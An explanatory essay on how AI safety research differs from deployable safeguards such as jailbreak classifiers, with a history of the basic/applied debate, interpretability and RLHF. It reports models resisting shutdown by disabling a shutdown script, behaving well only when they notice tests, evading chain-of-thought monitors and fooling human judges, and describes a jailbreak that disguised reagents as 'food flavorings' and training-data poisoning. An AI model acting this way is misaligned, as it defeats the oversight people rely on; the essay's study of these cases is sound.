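# AI safety research and the building of deployable safeguards

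## What is the difference between AI safety research and a deployable safeguard?

AI safety research mainly produces knowledge about how artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm and how to prevent it. A safeguard is a measure built into or placed around an AI system to prevent or limit harm, such as a filter on what users ask or training that makes a model refuse certain requests. Both mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer these models to the public as chatbots and as agents that carry out tasks for users.

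AI safety research produces findings, while work on a deployable safeguard produces a working system. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the evidence, describes a typical research finding: an attacker who slips as few as 250 malicious documents into a model's training data can make the model misbehave in response to chosen prompts. This finding is useful, but it doesn't protect anyone by itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a running system that a team at Anthropic built to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get harmful help out of a model despite its safety training. The system uses classifiers, models that sort text into classes (here harmful and harmless), and they have to do this while the user waits.

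A research result succeeds if it is true and new. The 250-document finding would still be a success if no company acted on it. A safeguard can be deployable without being new. It needs a named owner, and its detection rate, false alarm rate, cost and delay must be acceptable on real traffic, meaning the requests that users send, nearly all of which are harmless.

Research and safeguard work also differ in their time scales. Research takes as long as the question requires, and a sound result remains valid. Safeguard work has a launch deadline and then continues for as long as the model is available. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 the company delayed parts of the development and release of GPT-6 Astra, the most capable model it had broadly released, for several weeks while staff strengthened and tested the model's protections.

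Research and deployable safeguards also differ in who answers for failure. Researchers who publish a wrong result answer to other researchers, and the usual penalty is a correction or a failed replication. When a safeguard fails, people outside the company may get hurt, and the company that runs it is accountable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the model, describes how an internal report on the safeguards informed a recommendation by the company's Safety Advisory Group, after which OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards sufficient for public launch.

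Much now depends on such judgements. A company can argue that its model is safe because it lacks dangerous abilities, or because the safeguards would hold even if it had them. Until about May 2025 companies made the first argument, according to AI Lab Watch's *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. By that August Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI had all conceded that their strongest models might have dangerous biological capabilities. OpenAI went further with Astra, which it released on the basis of its safeguards after rating it "Critical", the level in OpenAI's own rules for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems unaided.

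### The layers around a deployed model

Developers stack safeguards. A request to a frontier model meets them in roughly this order:

1. Account and access rules settle who may use the model, and which of its abilities.
2. An input classifier checks the prompt before the model answers.
3. The model's own training leads it to refuse a harmful request, or to answer only the safe part.
4. An output classifier checks the answer as the model produces it, and can cut it off.
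5. Monitoring after the fact searches past activity for misuse that no single message gives away.
6. Human response means that staff investigate what the monitoring turns up, close accounts and repair the other layers.

Access rules involve no clever machine learning and are easy to overlook, but they can have a large effect. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue programme loosens the limits for authorised defensive security work. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit (a demonstration that a software flaw can be abused) without the programme and 92% with it. People come at the other end of the list because, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) point out, decisions in a chat application with millions of users come too quickly for a person to check each one.

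Real systems don't follow this order exactly. Anthropic's earlier design had separate input and output classifiers. Attackers got past it by telling the model to call chemical reagents "food flavorings", which made the answer look harmless to a classifier that had no access to the question. Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with its prompt. Astra's monitor for misalignment (behaviour outside what the user or developer intended) falls between an output classifier and monitoring after the fact. It tracks the agent's written reasoning and actions while the agent works, and can pause or end the conversation.

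Developers stack safeguards because every layer misses some attacks. If three layers each missed one attack in ten, and missed independently, one attack in a thousand would get through. Independence is the weakest assumption in that calculation. OpenAI trains Astra's refusals on biology separately from its classifiers so that the two are less likely to fail on the same prompts. Even so, Bengio and colleagues cite research in which attacks designed to break each layer defeated several layers together.

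### Four demands on a safeguard

Whether a safeguard that works in a demonstration is also deployable depends on its detection, false-positive rate, cost, delay, and upkeep.

Detection means catching the harm in question, including when people try to hide it. Cunningham and colleagues put their final system through more than 1,700 hours of red-teaming, in which people try to make a system fail. Testers had to find one strategy that would get it to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None got answers to all eight that were roughly as detailed as an unguarded model's. This is good evidence, but such results depend a lot on who does the testing. The paper also reports that an earlier version survived its paid testing programme on the same measure, and that experts outside the programme then broke it, with much effort and automated tools. Developers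 test safeguards singly and in combination, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective, as *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* observes.

The false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a safeguard wrongly flags or blocks. Even a small rate matters because harmful requests are rare. Suppose one exchange in 100,000 is harmful, and a classifier catches 95% of those while wrongly flagging 0.05% of the rest. In a million exchanges, it catches nine or ten harmful ones and flags about 500 harmless ones, so roughly one flag in 54 is correct. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, about one in 400 would be.

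Those two percentages come from Anthropic. The first version of its classifiers refused 0.38% of production traffic. Cunningham and colleagues write that this refusal rate, together with the computing it required, "limited the deployment viability" of the system. The newer version flagged 0.05% in a shadow deployment, in which the classifier runs on real traffic without acting on it. Both figures are refusal or flag rates. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the true false-positive rates could be somewhat lower.

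A classifier can catch everything by flagging everything, so a detection figure means little unless the false alarm rate is fixed. Before comparing the old design with the exchange classifier, the Anthropic team set both to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They then counted the serious vulnerabilities that red-teamers found: 13 in 695,000 queries for the old design and 2 in 226,000 for the exchange classifier. The new rate is about half the old one, but the exact ratio is unreliable because the new rate is based on only two events.

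OpenAI's tests of Astra's refusals on biology show the same trade-off. Astra's safety score on the most severe prompts was 0.998, up from 0.943 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But its score for not refusing harmless prompts fell from 0.989 to 0.978. Read as a share of prompts, that means needless refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI warned users that extra checks might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

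Cost and delay also matter, because a classifier that examines every exchange adds to the cost of each one. Anthropic's first version added 23% to computing costs, and the exchange classifier cost about 50% more than Cunningham and colleagues' implementation of the older design. The team reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier checks every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to an expensive classifier. Frequent mistakes by the cheap classifier are acceptable because it only escalates exchanges. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the second stage. In the final system, the first stage is a linear probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (numbers the model already computes while writing its answer) instead of its text. The whole system costs less than a fortieth as much as the exchange classifier alone.

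The choice of classifier also affects how long a user waits and how much each request costs. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) compares jailbreak detectors on F1, a score that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. A support vector machine, an old and simple technique that runs on an ordinary processor, scored up to 0.964, took as little as 3.4 milliseconds and cost $0.17 per million requests. A small language model scored 0.974, took 48.5 milliseconds and cost $13.54 per million requests, about eighty times as much for a gain of 0.01 in F1. These scores come from test data that resembled the training data, and the cheaper method may compare less well on new kinds of attack, which are a harder test. How much expense is acceptable depends on the stakes. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors all external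 use of Astra that involves tools, "with significant compute cost".

Upkeep is the demand on a deployable safeguard that has no real counterpart in research. People keep inventing jailbreaks, so a safeguard that was good enough at launch may not be good enough months later. *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts this work in its own category. Access safeguards keep threat actors out of a system, system safeguards stop those who get in from obtaining harmful behaviour, and maintenance safeguards keep both working over time. For Astra, OpenAI retests old jailbreaks to make sure they stay blocked and runs a round-the-clock programme to deal with new ones. Changing the model also creates work, because a probe fits the internal activations of one particular model and has to be replaced when the model is.

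### Safety and security

Some of these layers guard against hostile people and some against the model itself, and authors disagree about whether "safety" covers both. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) defines safety as avoiding unintended harm and security as withstanding deliberate attack. The difference affects which safeguard an engineer needs, as the paper illustrates with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the recipient detect accidental corruption. But an attacker can alter the message and recompute the checksum, and guarding against that requires a secret key.

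Dividing safety from security by intent is useful for choosing tools, but it fits the safeguards described above poorly. A jailbreak is a deliberate attack, so a classifier that blocks jailbreaks ought to count as security, yet Lin and colleagues list content moderation filters among the mechanisms of safety. OpenAI built Astra's cyber safeguards against both malicious users and unauthorised action by the model when no malicious user is present, so dividing by intent would split that one set of safeguards between two fields.

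Other authors use the words more loosely. The *International AI Safety Report* counts malicious use as a safety matter. The UK institute changed its name from AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, and its principles separate misuse safeguards from "security safeguards" against the theft of models. The broad usage fits the work better, so from here on "AI safety" covers harm from misuse and from a model's own unintended behaviour. "Security" means protecting the AI system from theft and tampering, including its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its data and the computers it runs on.

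### Stokes's table

In *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997), the political scientist Donald Stokes objected to treating basic and applied research as opposite ends of one line. People do basic research to understand something without a particular use in view, and applied research to solve a particular practical problem. His objection also applies to classing safety research as basic and safeguards as applied. Stokes asked separately whether a piece of work seeks fundamental understanding and whether considerations of use guided the choice of it. The answers make a two-by-two table, shown here with Stokes's own examples and one piece of AI safety work in each of the three cells he named.

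| | Not chosen for its use | Chosen for its use |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks understanding | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr, atomic physics): the insecure-code finding in Bengio and colleagues | Use-inspired basic research (Louis Pasteur, microbiology): the study of Astra's reasoning by OpenAI |
| Does not seek understanding | No named category | Pure applied research (Thomas Edison, invention): the jailbreak classifiers of Cunningham and colleagues |

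In the insecure-code work, researchers further trained models on insecure computer code and found that the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. The result is about how the effects of training on one thing spread to others, and it doesn't come with a safeguard, which is a reason to put it with Bohr in Stokes's cell for pure basic research. But Bengio and colleagues use it in a discussion of how little it takes for attackers to get round safeguards, so it also has a practical use. One could even argue that nothing in AI safety belongs in this cell, since the whole field exists to prevent harm. Stokes's test depends on why the researchers chose the problem, which is often unclear from a published paper.

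OpenAI studied how much Astra can control its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and whether it can keep incriminating material out of it. The study found that Astra is better at this than its predecessor and sometimes evades the monitors when instructed to. The question is about how such models work, but it also has practical importance for OpenAI because its monitors read that reasoning. A sceptic could call the study product testing because it covered one company's model and appeared with the launch. It seems to belong in Pasteur's quadrant, the category for research that seeks both basic understanding and practical use, if the findings carry over to other models, which remains to be seen.

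The Anthropic classifiers look like the clearest case of the three. Cunningham and colleagues wanted a cheaper filter with fewer false alarms, and built one. In doing so, they also learned a little about what a model's internal states contain. Probes on the model's activations appear to pick up signals that a separate classifier reading the text misses, so the two together do better than either alone.

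## Where did the line between basic and applied safety research come from?

The split between basic and applied research that Stokes objected to is older than AI safety. Its best-known statement is in *Science—the Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), a report to the American president by the engineer Vannevar Bush. Bush ran the Office of Scientific Research and Development, which organised much of the country's research during the Second World War. President Roosevelt had asked him, among other things, how the government could aid research from then on.

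Bush wrote that "basic research is performed without thought of practical ends". It produces general knowledge, which helps with many practical problems but may not fully solve any of them. Applied research supplies the complete answers. Nobody can predict what a single basic investigation will yield, but he thought it statistically certain that some would lead to important and useful discoveries. Companies have fixed goals and commercial pressures, so they won't fund enough basic research, and most government laboratories do applied research. Basic research therefore falls mainly to universities and research institutes, which he thought needed public money.

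The spending figures seemed to support Bush. By his estimates, annual research spending by industry and government rose from $140 million to $309 million between 1930 and 1940, while spending by colleges and universities rose only from $20 million to $31 million. He proposed a new agency with stable funding, which would leave institutions to choose and run their own research. Congress created the National Science Foundation in 1950, in a somewhat different form. The plan for the agency ran into trouble along the way, as Stokes recounts in *Completing the Bush Model*, but people who shared its aims kept using Bush's picture of how science leads to technology. Bush's report also made "basic research" a common term.

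### The linear model and its critics

That picture became known as the linear model of innovation, in which basic research comes first, then applied research and development, then production and diffusion. The historian Benoît Godin found the model's origin much less clear than many writers suggest when they trace it to Bush. He writes in *The Linear model of innovation* (2006) that people who used or attacked the model rarely cited a source for it, and that it took shape in three steps, through three scientific communities. One important figure was W. Rupert Maclaurin, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who, according to Godin, analysed innovation as a series of stages in the 1940s and 1950s.

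Godin thinks statistics are a main reason the model has survived so much criticism. Once an agency counts spending on basic research, applied research and development separately, people use those categories to plan and argue. The categories can be rough, and Bush admitted that his own figures rested on "arbitrary definitions".

In 1986, the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg proposed the best-known alternative to linear models of innovation. They wrote in *An Overview of Innovation* that linear models "badly misspecify" what causes innovation, because the real process is uncertain and somewhat disorderly. In their chain-linked model, innovation usually starts when someone notices an unmet need in the market. Designers try to meet it with existing knowledge. They return to an earlier stage when they find problems in testing, production or sales, and turn to new research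 when existing knowledge isn't enough.

Anthropic's jailbreak classifiers fit this account quite well, because after problems with the first version, the team went back to study what a model's internal activations reveal. In the linear model, that research would have come first. But one case can't settle the matter, and some historians doubt that anyone ever held the linear model in the crude form its critics attack.

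Another explanation for the line between basic and applied work is that it benefits the people who draw it. In *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, the sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983) uses the term "boundary-work" for how scientists separate science from other activities. He argues that drawing this boundary helps scientists win authority and career opportunities, deny them to people they regard as pseudoscientists, and keep politicians from interfering in research.

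Gieryn was writing about science and non-science, so applying his idea to basic and applied research extends it. The idea still fits the 1945 report, which asks for public money and for researchers' freedom to decide how to use it. That is a reason to check what each side stands to gain from the distinction, but it doesn't show that Bush was wrong, since a distinction can be useful to the people who draw it and still be accurate.

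The older terms "pure science" and "applied science" describe science as an outcome, according to Godin and Schauz (2016), while the newer terms "basic research" and "applied research" describe it as an activity. A line between activities can easily turn into a line between jobs, departments and budgets.

### How close should safety research be to working systems?

Vannevar Bush distinguished basic from applied research by whether it had a practical purpose. The whole field of AI safety had one, so people disagreed instead about how close research should be to existing systems.

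The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small non-profit in Berkeley, preferred to work on basic theory. In 2014, Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein set out its technical agenda, which listed gaps in the theory of rational agents. These included how an agent should reason about a world that contains the agent, how it should treat mathematical facts that it hasn't had time to work out, and why it would let people correct it or switch it off. Nobody knew how to solve such problems even with unlimited computing power, and MIRI took this as a sign that the basic ideas were missing.

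In a 2015 essay, *MIRI's Approach*, Soares compared the problem to computer chess. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained how a machine with unlimited computing power could play perfectly. No computer beat the world champion in a match until 1997, but engineers had long known what they were trying to approximate. MIRI wanted that kind of understanding for safe AI before anyone built a system powerful enough to need it.

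The main objection was that the theory might have little to do with the AI people would build. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, raised it in 2016 after asking reviewers to assess several MIRI papers. It gave MIRI $500,000 but said it had strong reservations about the research, including doubts about whether the work would reduce the risks of advanced AI.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, moved much closer to ordinary machine learning. It discusses accidents, meaning unintended harm from badly designed systems, and uses a cleaning robot as its running example. The robot might knock over a vase because nobody told it that vases matter. If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it might switch off its camera. The paper groups such failures into five research problems and suggests experiments on each that researchers could already run.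 It argues that people can study accidents productively without first agreeing about extreme scenarios.

This made safety a respectable topic for people who already trained models. The objection was that such experiments might miss the worst failures. A weak robot that switches off its camera is easy to catch, but a system that understood its designers' tests could behave well during them and badly afterwards. No robot in 2016 could do that. MIRI published its own machine-learning agenda that summer and continued to focus on systems much more capable than any that existed.

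Paul Christiano, who had also worked on *Concrete Problems*, gave a different reason for staying close to existing methods. In his essay *Prosaic AI alignment* (2016), he pointed out that people might build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches humans at most kinds of intellectual work, just by scaling up techniques they already had, without any deep new insight into intelligence. If so, researchers could start on the alignment problem at once, because they already had the main ingredients of the systems they would have to align. If AGI needed some unknown idea, researchers would find it hard to prepare in any detail.

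Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, argued the opposing case in 2018. He criticised a scheme of Christiano's in which many copies of a modest, well-behaved system work together to oversee a stronger one. Yudkowsky doubted that the copies would still behave well when combined, because training produces systems whose workings nobody understands, and small flaws in each copy might grow when thousands of them depend on one another. This was also an objection to prosaic alignment in general, at least for anyone who thought that safety required understanding the parts.

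Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, wanted to test such worries on real models. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), she discussed models that contain more knowledge of some subject than their supervisors have. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, had been trained on a great deal of medical text. The problem was how someone without medical training could get it to give the best advice it could, instead of advice that merely sounded right. In one test design, later known as sandwiching, non-experts try to train or supervise the model, and experts who take no part in the supervision then check how well they did. This lets researchers practise supervising models that exceed their supervisors' knowledge while experts can still check the answers.

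In her essay, Cotra herself raised the most awkward objection, that this work looked suspiciously like what a company would do for profit. Customers want good medical advice from a model, so companies have their own reasons to work on it. Her case therefore depends on picking problems that easy commercial fixes won't solve, such as how people can supervise a model when they can't judge its answers. Another objection was that the work might not help with a model that behaves well only until it can get away with behaving badly.

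In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), Anthropic argued that safety researchers need access to frontier models, because some dangerous behaviour may appear only in very capable models and some safety methods work only on large ones. The document also divides the research into "alignment capabilities" work, which develops ways to train models to behave better, and "alignment science", which tries to find out whether those methods work. This division is closer to the distinction between safeguards and research than anything in the earlier agendas.

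The obvious objection to Anthropic's position is that building frontier models to study them speeds up the development of the systems that cause the danger. Anthropic acknowledged this risk and argued that the safety benefits could justify it. Readers had to take much of that judgement on trust, because the company's business depended on the same models.

Gieryn's idea partly applies here. MIRI, which had no large models, argued for work that didn't need them, while Anthropic, which had them, argued that safety research needed them. This match between resources and arguments may not be a coincidence. But beliefs can also come first, since people who thought frontier models were essential had a reason to found a company that would build them. The available models also changed, and in 2014 there was no capable chatbot in which a researcher could have studied deception.

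### The separate origins of product safety

Much of the work behind the filters, account bans and review teams that surround a chatbot today descends from content moderation, which developed on websites and social networks. None of the agendas above led directly to these safeguards. Auction sites had to deal with fraud, and video and social media companies had to decide what to remove, often within hours and in many languages. "Trust and safety" became the usual name for the teams that did this work.

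The people came from other backgrounds too. In *The New Governors* (2018), legal scholar Kate Klonick found that lawyers versed in American free-speech law had a large influence on the early rules at Facebook, YouTube and Twitter. Investigators, policy specialists and engineers worked alongside them, and large numbers of contractors reviewed posts. Their managers usually ran legal, policy, operations or product departments. Success meant less abuse on the site without too many wrongful removals, and few of these jobs required publishing papers.

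The tools were often simple and had to work at great scale. PhotoDNA, which Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009, turns an image into a short digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of known images of child sexual abuse, so it can detect copies without analysing what an image shows. Trust-and-safety staff set up their own professional association in 2020 and later a conference.

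Many members of responsible-AI teams came from another background, having studied fairness, privacy or the social effects of technology. They asked, for example, whether a face-analysis system made more mistakes on darker-skinned women. Their main academic meeting grew out of workshops on fairness in machine learning that began in 2014, the same year as MIRI's agenda, but few people were involved in both. Fairness researchers mostly studied how systems already in use harmed people, while MIRI focused on systems that did not yet exist.

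Language models brought these traditions together. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (2022), by Todor Markov and colleagues at OpenAI, describes how they built a classifier for hateful, sexual, violent and similar text. Much of the paper is about writing clear categories, keeping human labels consistent, and finding rare examples in production traffic. Content moderators would recognise all of these problems. They have little to do with whether an advanced AI shares human goals, but a company needs to solve them before it can run a filter on a product with millions of users.

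People tend to confuse two lines. One, within AI safety, separates work on theory from work on current models. The other separates AI safety as a whole from the older trades that kept online products usable. A researcher who studies deception in a frontier model does applied work by MIRI's standards, but may never have worked with anyone who handles complaints about false positives.

### The turn in interpretability

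The argument within AI safety resumed in late 2025 in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out what a neural network is computing from the numbers inside it. Their most ambitious aim is to reverse-engineer a network completely and explain every component.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave up full reverse-engineering of models as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) wrote that the team had been disappointed by its progress towards that goal, and that most existing techniques struggled with long reasoning and with agents in complex environments. Sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into more readable parts, had helped less than the team hoped. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had been moving this way for some time. By July 2025, according to podcast host Rob Wiblin's summary of an interview with him, Nanda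 no longer expected full reverse-engineering, but thought that catching 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time might be enough when combined with other methods.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* proposes that researchers choose a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would clearly help AGI go well, and then a "proxy task" on today's models that measures progress towards it. It recommends trying simple methods first, such as prompting the model or reading its written reasoning, and building more complicated ones only if these fail. It also allows curiosity-driven research, but with a time limit. The team looks for promising results within two weeks and drops a direction if it finds none.

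Its main example comes from Anthropic, where a team led by Jack Lindsey was auditing Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on the existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, but the model had also become much better at noticing tests, and behaved well when it noticed one. Lindsey's team found a direction in the model's activations that corresponded to awareness of being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%.

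This result is useful because the audit had stopped working and the fix was simple, but it isn't conclusive. The subtracted direction might have contained some concepts related to misalignment, so removing it might have caused part of the bad behaviour instead of revealing it. Nanda and his colleagues don't think that happened, but they say it should be checked.

One case from the team's own work required no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was notified while solving maths problems that it would be shut down before it had finished, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The team read the model's reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they changed the prompt to put shutdown above everything else, it always complied. The proposal also mentions later work by the research group Palisade, in which some of OpenAI's Codex models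 occasionally resisted even with such an instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* distinguishes its proposal from applied interpretability, which it describes as taking a real task, such as monitoring for misuse, and trying to do it well. In the proposal, a proxy task is only a check on whether researchers have learned something that matters. It can even be a test of understanding, as in a cited experiment where researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and others who didn't know the goal tried to find it. In Stokes's terms, the proposal is a defence of use-inspired basic research, with strict limits on how long researchers can go without evidence.

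Several people thought the rules were too strict. One commenter on the proposal argued that important breakthroughs rarely come with a plan for their use, and asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin having to predict the effects of a theory before inventing it. This commenter thought much of the safety field had settled for small improvements and no longer tried to solve misalignment. Another replied that nearly all progress comes from small improvements. A third pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the progress in AI that now worries people.

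The Newton argument is close to Bush's and has the same strength, which is that nobody knows in advance which curiosity-driven project will prove useful. But Bush was asking a country to fund a great many projects for a long time. Nanda and his colleagues think AGI may be fairly near, in which case a discovery that needs thirty years to become useful would come too late. They accept that basic science might produce the largest breakthroughs and that some of the field should pursue it, though they disagree among themselves about how much. They claim that too many interpretability researchers already choose this work because they enjoy it, but admit that it's hard to judge how many do.

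Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, gives a fuller defence of the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which presents his personal opinion. He offers two reasons to want full understanding. First, it would help people decide between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, for example when judging whether a model is scheming. He compares this to a programmer switching from print statements to a debugger. Second, understanding why a safety method works should also show when it will stop working, which matters because future models may be very different from present ones.

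Gao also rejects the idea that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can remove everything outside the part of a network that supposedly explains a behaviour and see whether the behaviour remains. A well-known explanation from 2022 needed more than two dozen attention heads (components that move information between words), each with 64 channels. His team has since explained behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, as Gao says, because his team trained new models to be easy to interpret, while the earlier researchers worked on an existing one. His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small language model from 2018, which is still very far from a frontier model.

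A commenter on Gao's post questioned whether "full understanding" refers to anything achievable. A large model contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind, and even one complete answer would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else. The commenter asked why, if the goal is only a more reliable partial answer, that shouldn't be called pragmatic too. The commenter liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue.

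Other defenders worried that if a developer uses a probe to detect bad intentions and then trains the model until the probe no longer detects any, the model may learn to conceal its intentions from the probe. One commenter argued that deeper understanding would be harder to fool in this way and would help developers correct the cause instead of the signal. That is plausible, but nobody has shown it on a frontier model. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* makes the related complaint that ambitious work could in principle provide guarantees, such as that an AI is honestly reporting its beliefs, while it's unclear what pragmatic work offers on that scale.

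The two camps agree on more than their titles suggest. Gao also wants hard tests, and Nanda's team at DeepMind would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked. They disagree mainly about what a test should measure. Gao wants to measure how much of the network an explanation captures, while Nanda's team wants to know whether the explanation helps with a problem that matters for safety. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a December 2025 reply to both, argues that each is right about something important but misses something.

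A field may not be able to keep both measures. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that it can't, because methods that look inside a model have extra overhead and still have to beat simpler methods without it. Only the projects that win this comparison survive, even if others taught researchers more. DeepMind's proposal does recommend comparing against simple methods, which is plainly the right test for a safeguard that has to run on real traffic. But if researchers use it to choose between studies meant to explain how models work, they could easily reject the better one.

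## How does a research result become a deployed safeguard?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback took more than five years to get from a research paper to a chatbot with millions of users. Anthropic published its jailbreak classifiers in early 2025 and used them to protect a commercial model less than four months later. Google DeepMind already had probes running in Gemini, its main family of models, when its researchers described them in January 2026. All of these methods worked in early experiments but needed large changes before a company could run them in a product.

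### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to earn more. Someone has to write the rule that sets the reward, but for many tasks nobody knows how. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot scrambling an egg. Any rule simple enough to write down will probably reward some behaviour its designer didn't want. The paper connects this problem with the wider worry that AI systems might pursue objectives that differ from what people value.

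People can often recognise good behaviour that they can't define or demonstrate. But these systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to score all of it would have cost far too much. The team's answer was to train a second network, now usually called a reward model, to predict what a person would say. The method repeats three steps:

1. The system acts, and ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
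2. A person watches pairs of short clips of its behaviour and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model learns from those choices, and its predictions supply the reward in step 1.

The reward model gives each moment of a clip a number, and the numbers add up to a total R for the clip. The predicted probability that a person prefers clip A to clip B is then

P(A preferred to B) = e^(R_A) / (e^(R_A) + e^(R_B))

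If the two clips have equal totals, the predicted chance that a person chooses clip A is 50%. If clip A leads by one point, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the recorded choices as well as possible. The team also assumed that people choose at random 10% of the time, because even a careful judge sometimes gets an obvious pair wrong.

Training a reward model on people's judgments made human feedback practical. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and between fifteen minutes and five hours of their time was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robot tasks. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of feedback. People had to keep judging during training, because otherwise the system could exploit weaknesses in the reward model. The system could also fool the judges. OpenAI's announcement of the work described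 a simulated robot hand that learned to hover between the camera and an object, so that it only seemed to be holding it.

OpenAI applied the method to language models in 2019 and ran into a similar problem. Its summarisation models mostly copied whole sentences from the articles. The human labellers liked these summaries, possibly because a copied sentence is easy to check. For a new version in 2020, the researchers worked much more closely with the labellers and kept checking the quality of their judgements.

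InstructGPT (2022) was the version that reached customers. Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI started from GPT-3, which had learned to continue text and might answer a question with more questions. Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The team trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to give answers that the reward model scored highly. Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (learned numbers) to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The training made the model worse at some standard language tests, so the team mixed some of the original text-prediction training back in, which recovered most of the loss.

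OpenAI made the InstructGPT models the default for developers in January 2022 and released ChatGPT, which it trained in a similar way, that November. Other companies also adopted the training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became a standard way to make chat models more helpful and more likely to refuse harmful requests.

### Did RLHF mainly speed up products?

InstructGPT followed instructions better than GPT-3, including harmful ones. When researchers explicitly asked for toxic text, it produced more than GPT-3 did. The training method teaches a model to do what its raters reward, so the model's safety is limited by the instructions the raters were given.

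Critics in the AI safety community argued that safety researchers had helped make language models useful enough to sell, which drew money and people into building more powerful ones. One critic called ChatGPT by far the most successful AI product to date and thought it had plausibly led to $10 billion of investment. Critics also worried that RLHF hides problems, since a model trained to get high ratings may learn to conceal its faults from raters.

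Paul Christiano, who worked on RLHF from 2017 to 2020, defended that work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He still stood behind his reasons for doing it and was unpersuaded by arguments that it had done more harm than good. He thought the simplest plausible way to align AI was for people, perhaps with help from AI systems, to evaluate a model's actions and train it on those evaluations. He expected problems with this approach once people could no longer judge the model's actions. But the more advanced schemes meant to address those problems also depend on learning from expensive human judgement, and in 2017 many researchers doubted that even the basic version was practical.

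Christiano thought RLHF research had little effect on the speed of AI development, because imitating good answers worked nearly as well for products at the time and companies would have developed RLHF themselves once it became valuable. He also argued that avoiding it could lead people to underestimate their models for longer and make progress more abrupt when they discovered what the models could do. He didn't claim that all work on RLHF is good for safety, and he warned against treating progress in RLHF as progress in alignment.

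The size of the 2017 paper's effect remains a matter of judgement, since nobody can rerun these years without it, and Christiano was judging his own work. His claim that others would have developed the method is credible, because ChatGPT also depended on a far stronger underlying model than earlier chatbots had, and companies with a model like that have good reason to look for ways to steer it. But if companies would soon have developed RLHF anyway, developing it early did less to speed up products and also less to improve safety. Christiano's case then rests mostly on the head start for research on supervising models whose work people can't easily check.

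Commercial demand clearly helped bring RLHF into general use. A jailbreak classifier lacks this advantage because most customers will notice it only if it blocks something harmless.

### Constitutional Classifiers

In an automated test by Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with only its refusal training blocked just 14% of a large set of jailbreak prompts. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried to block the jailbreaks that got through with classifiers that they could retrain quickly when a new danger appeared.

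The team began with written rules, which they called a constitution. It lists kinds of content the classifiers should allow, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and kinds they should block, such as instructions for purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without refusal training then wrote prompts and answers of every kind listed. The team translated and paraphrased these examples and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks. They also had a language model invent new attacks, and added ordinary harmless text so the classifiers would learn to allow it.

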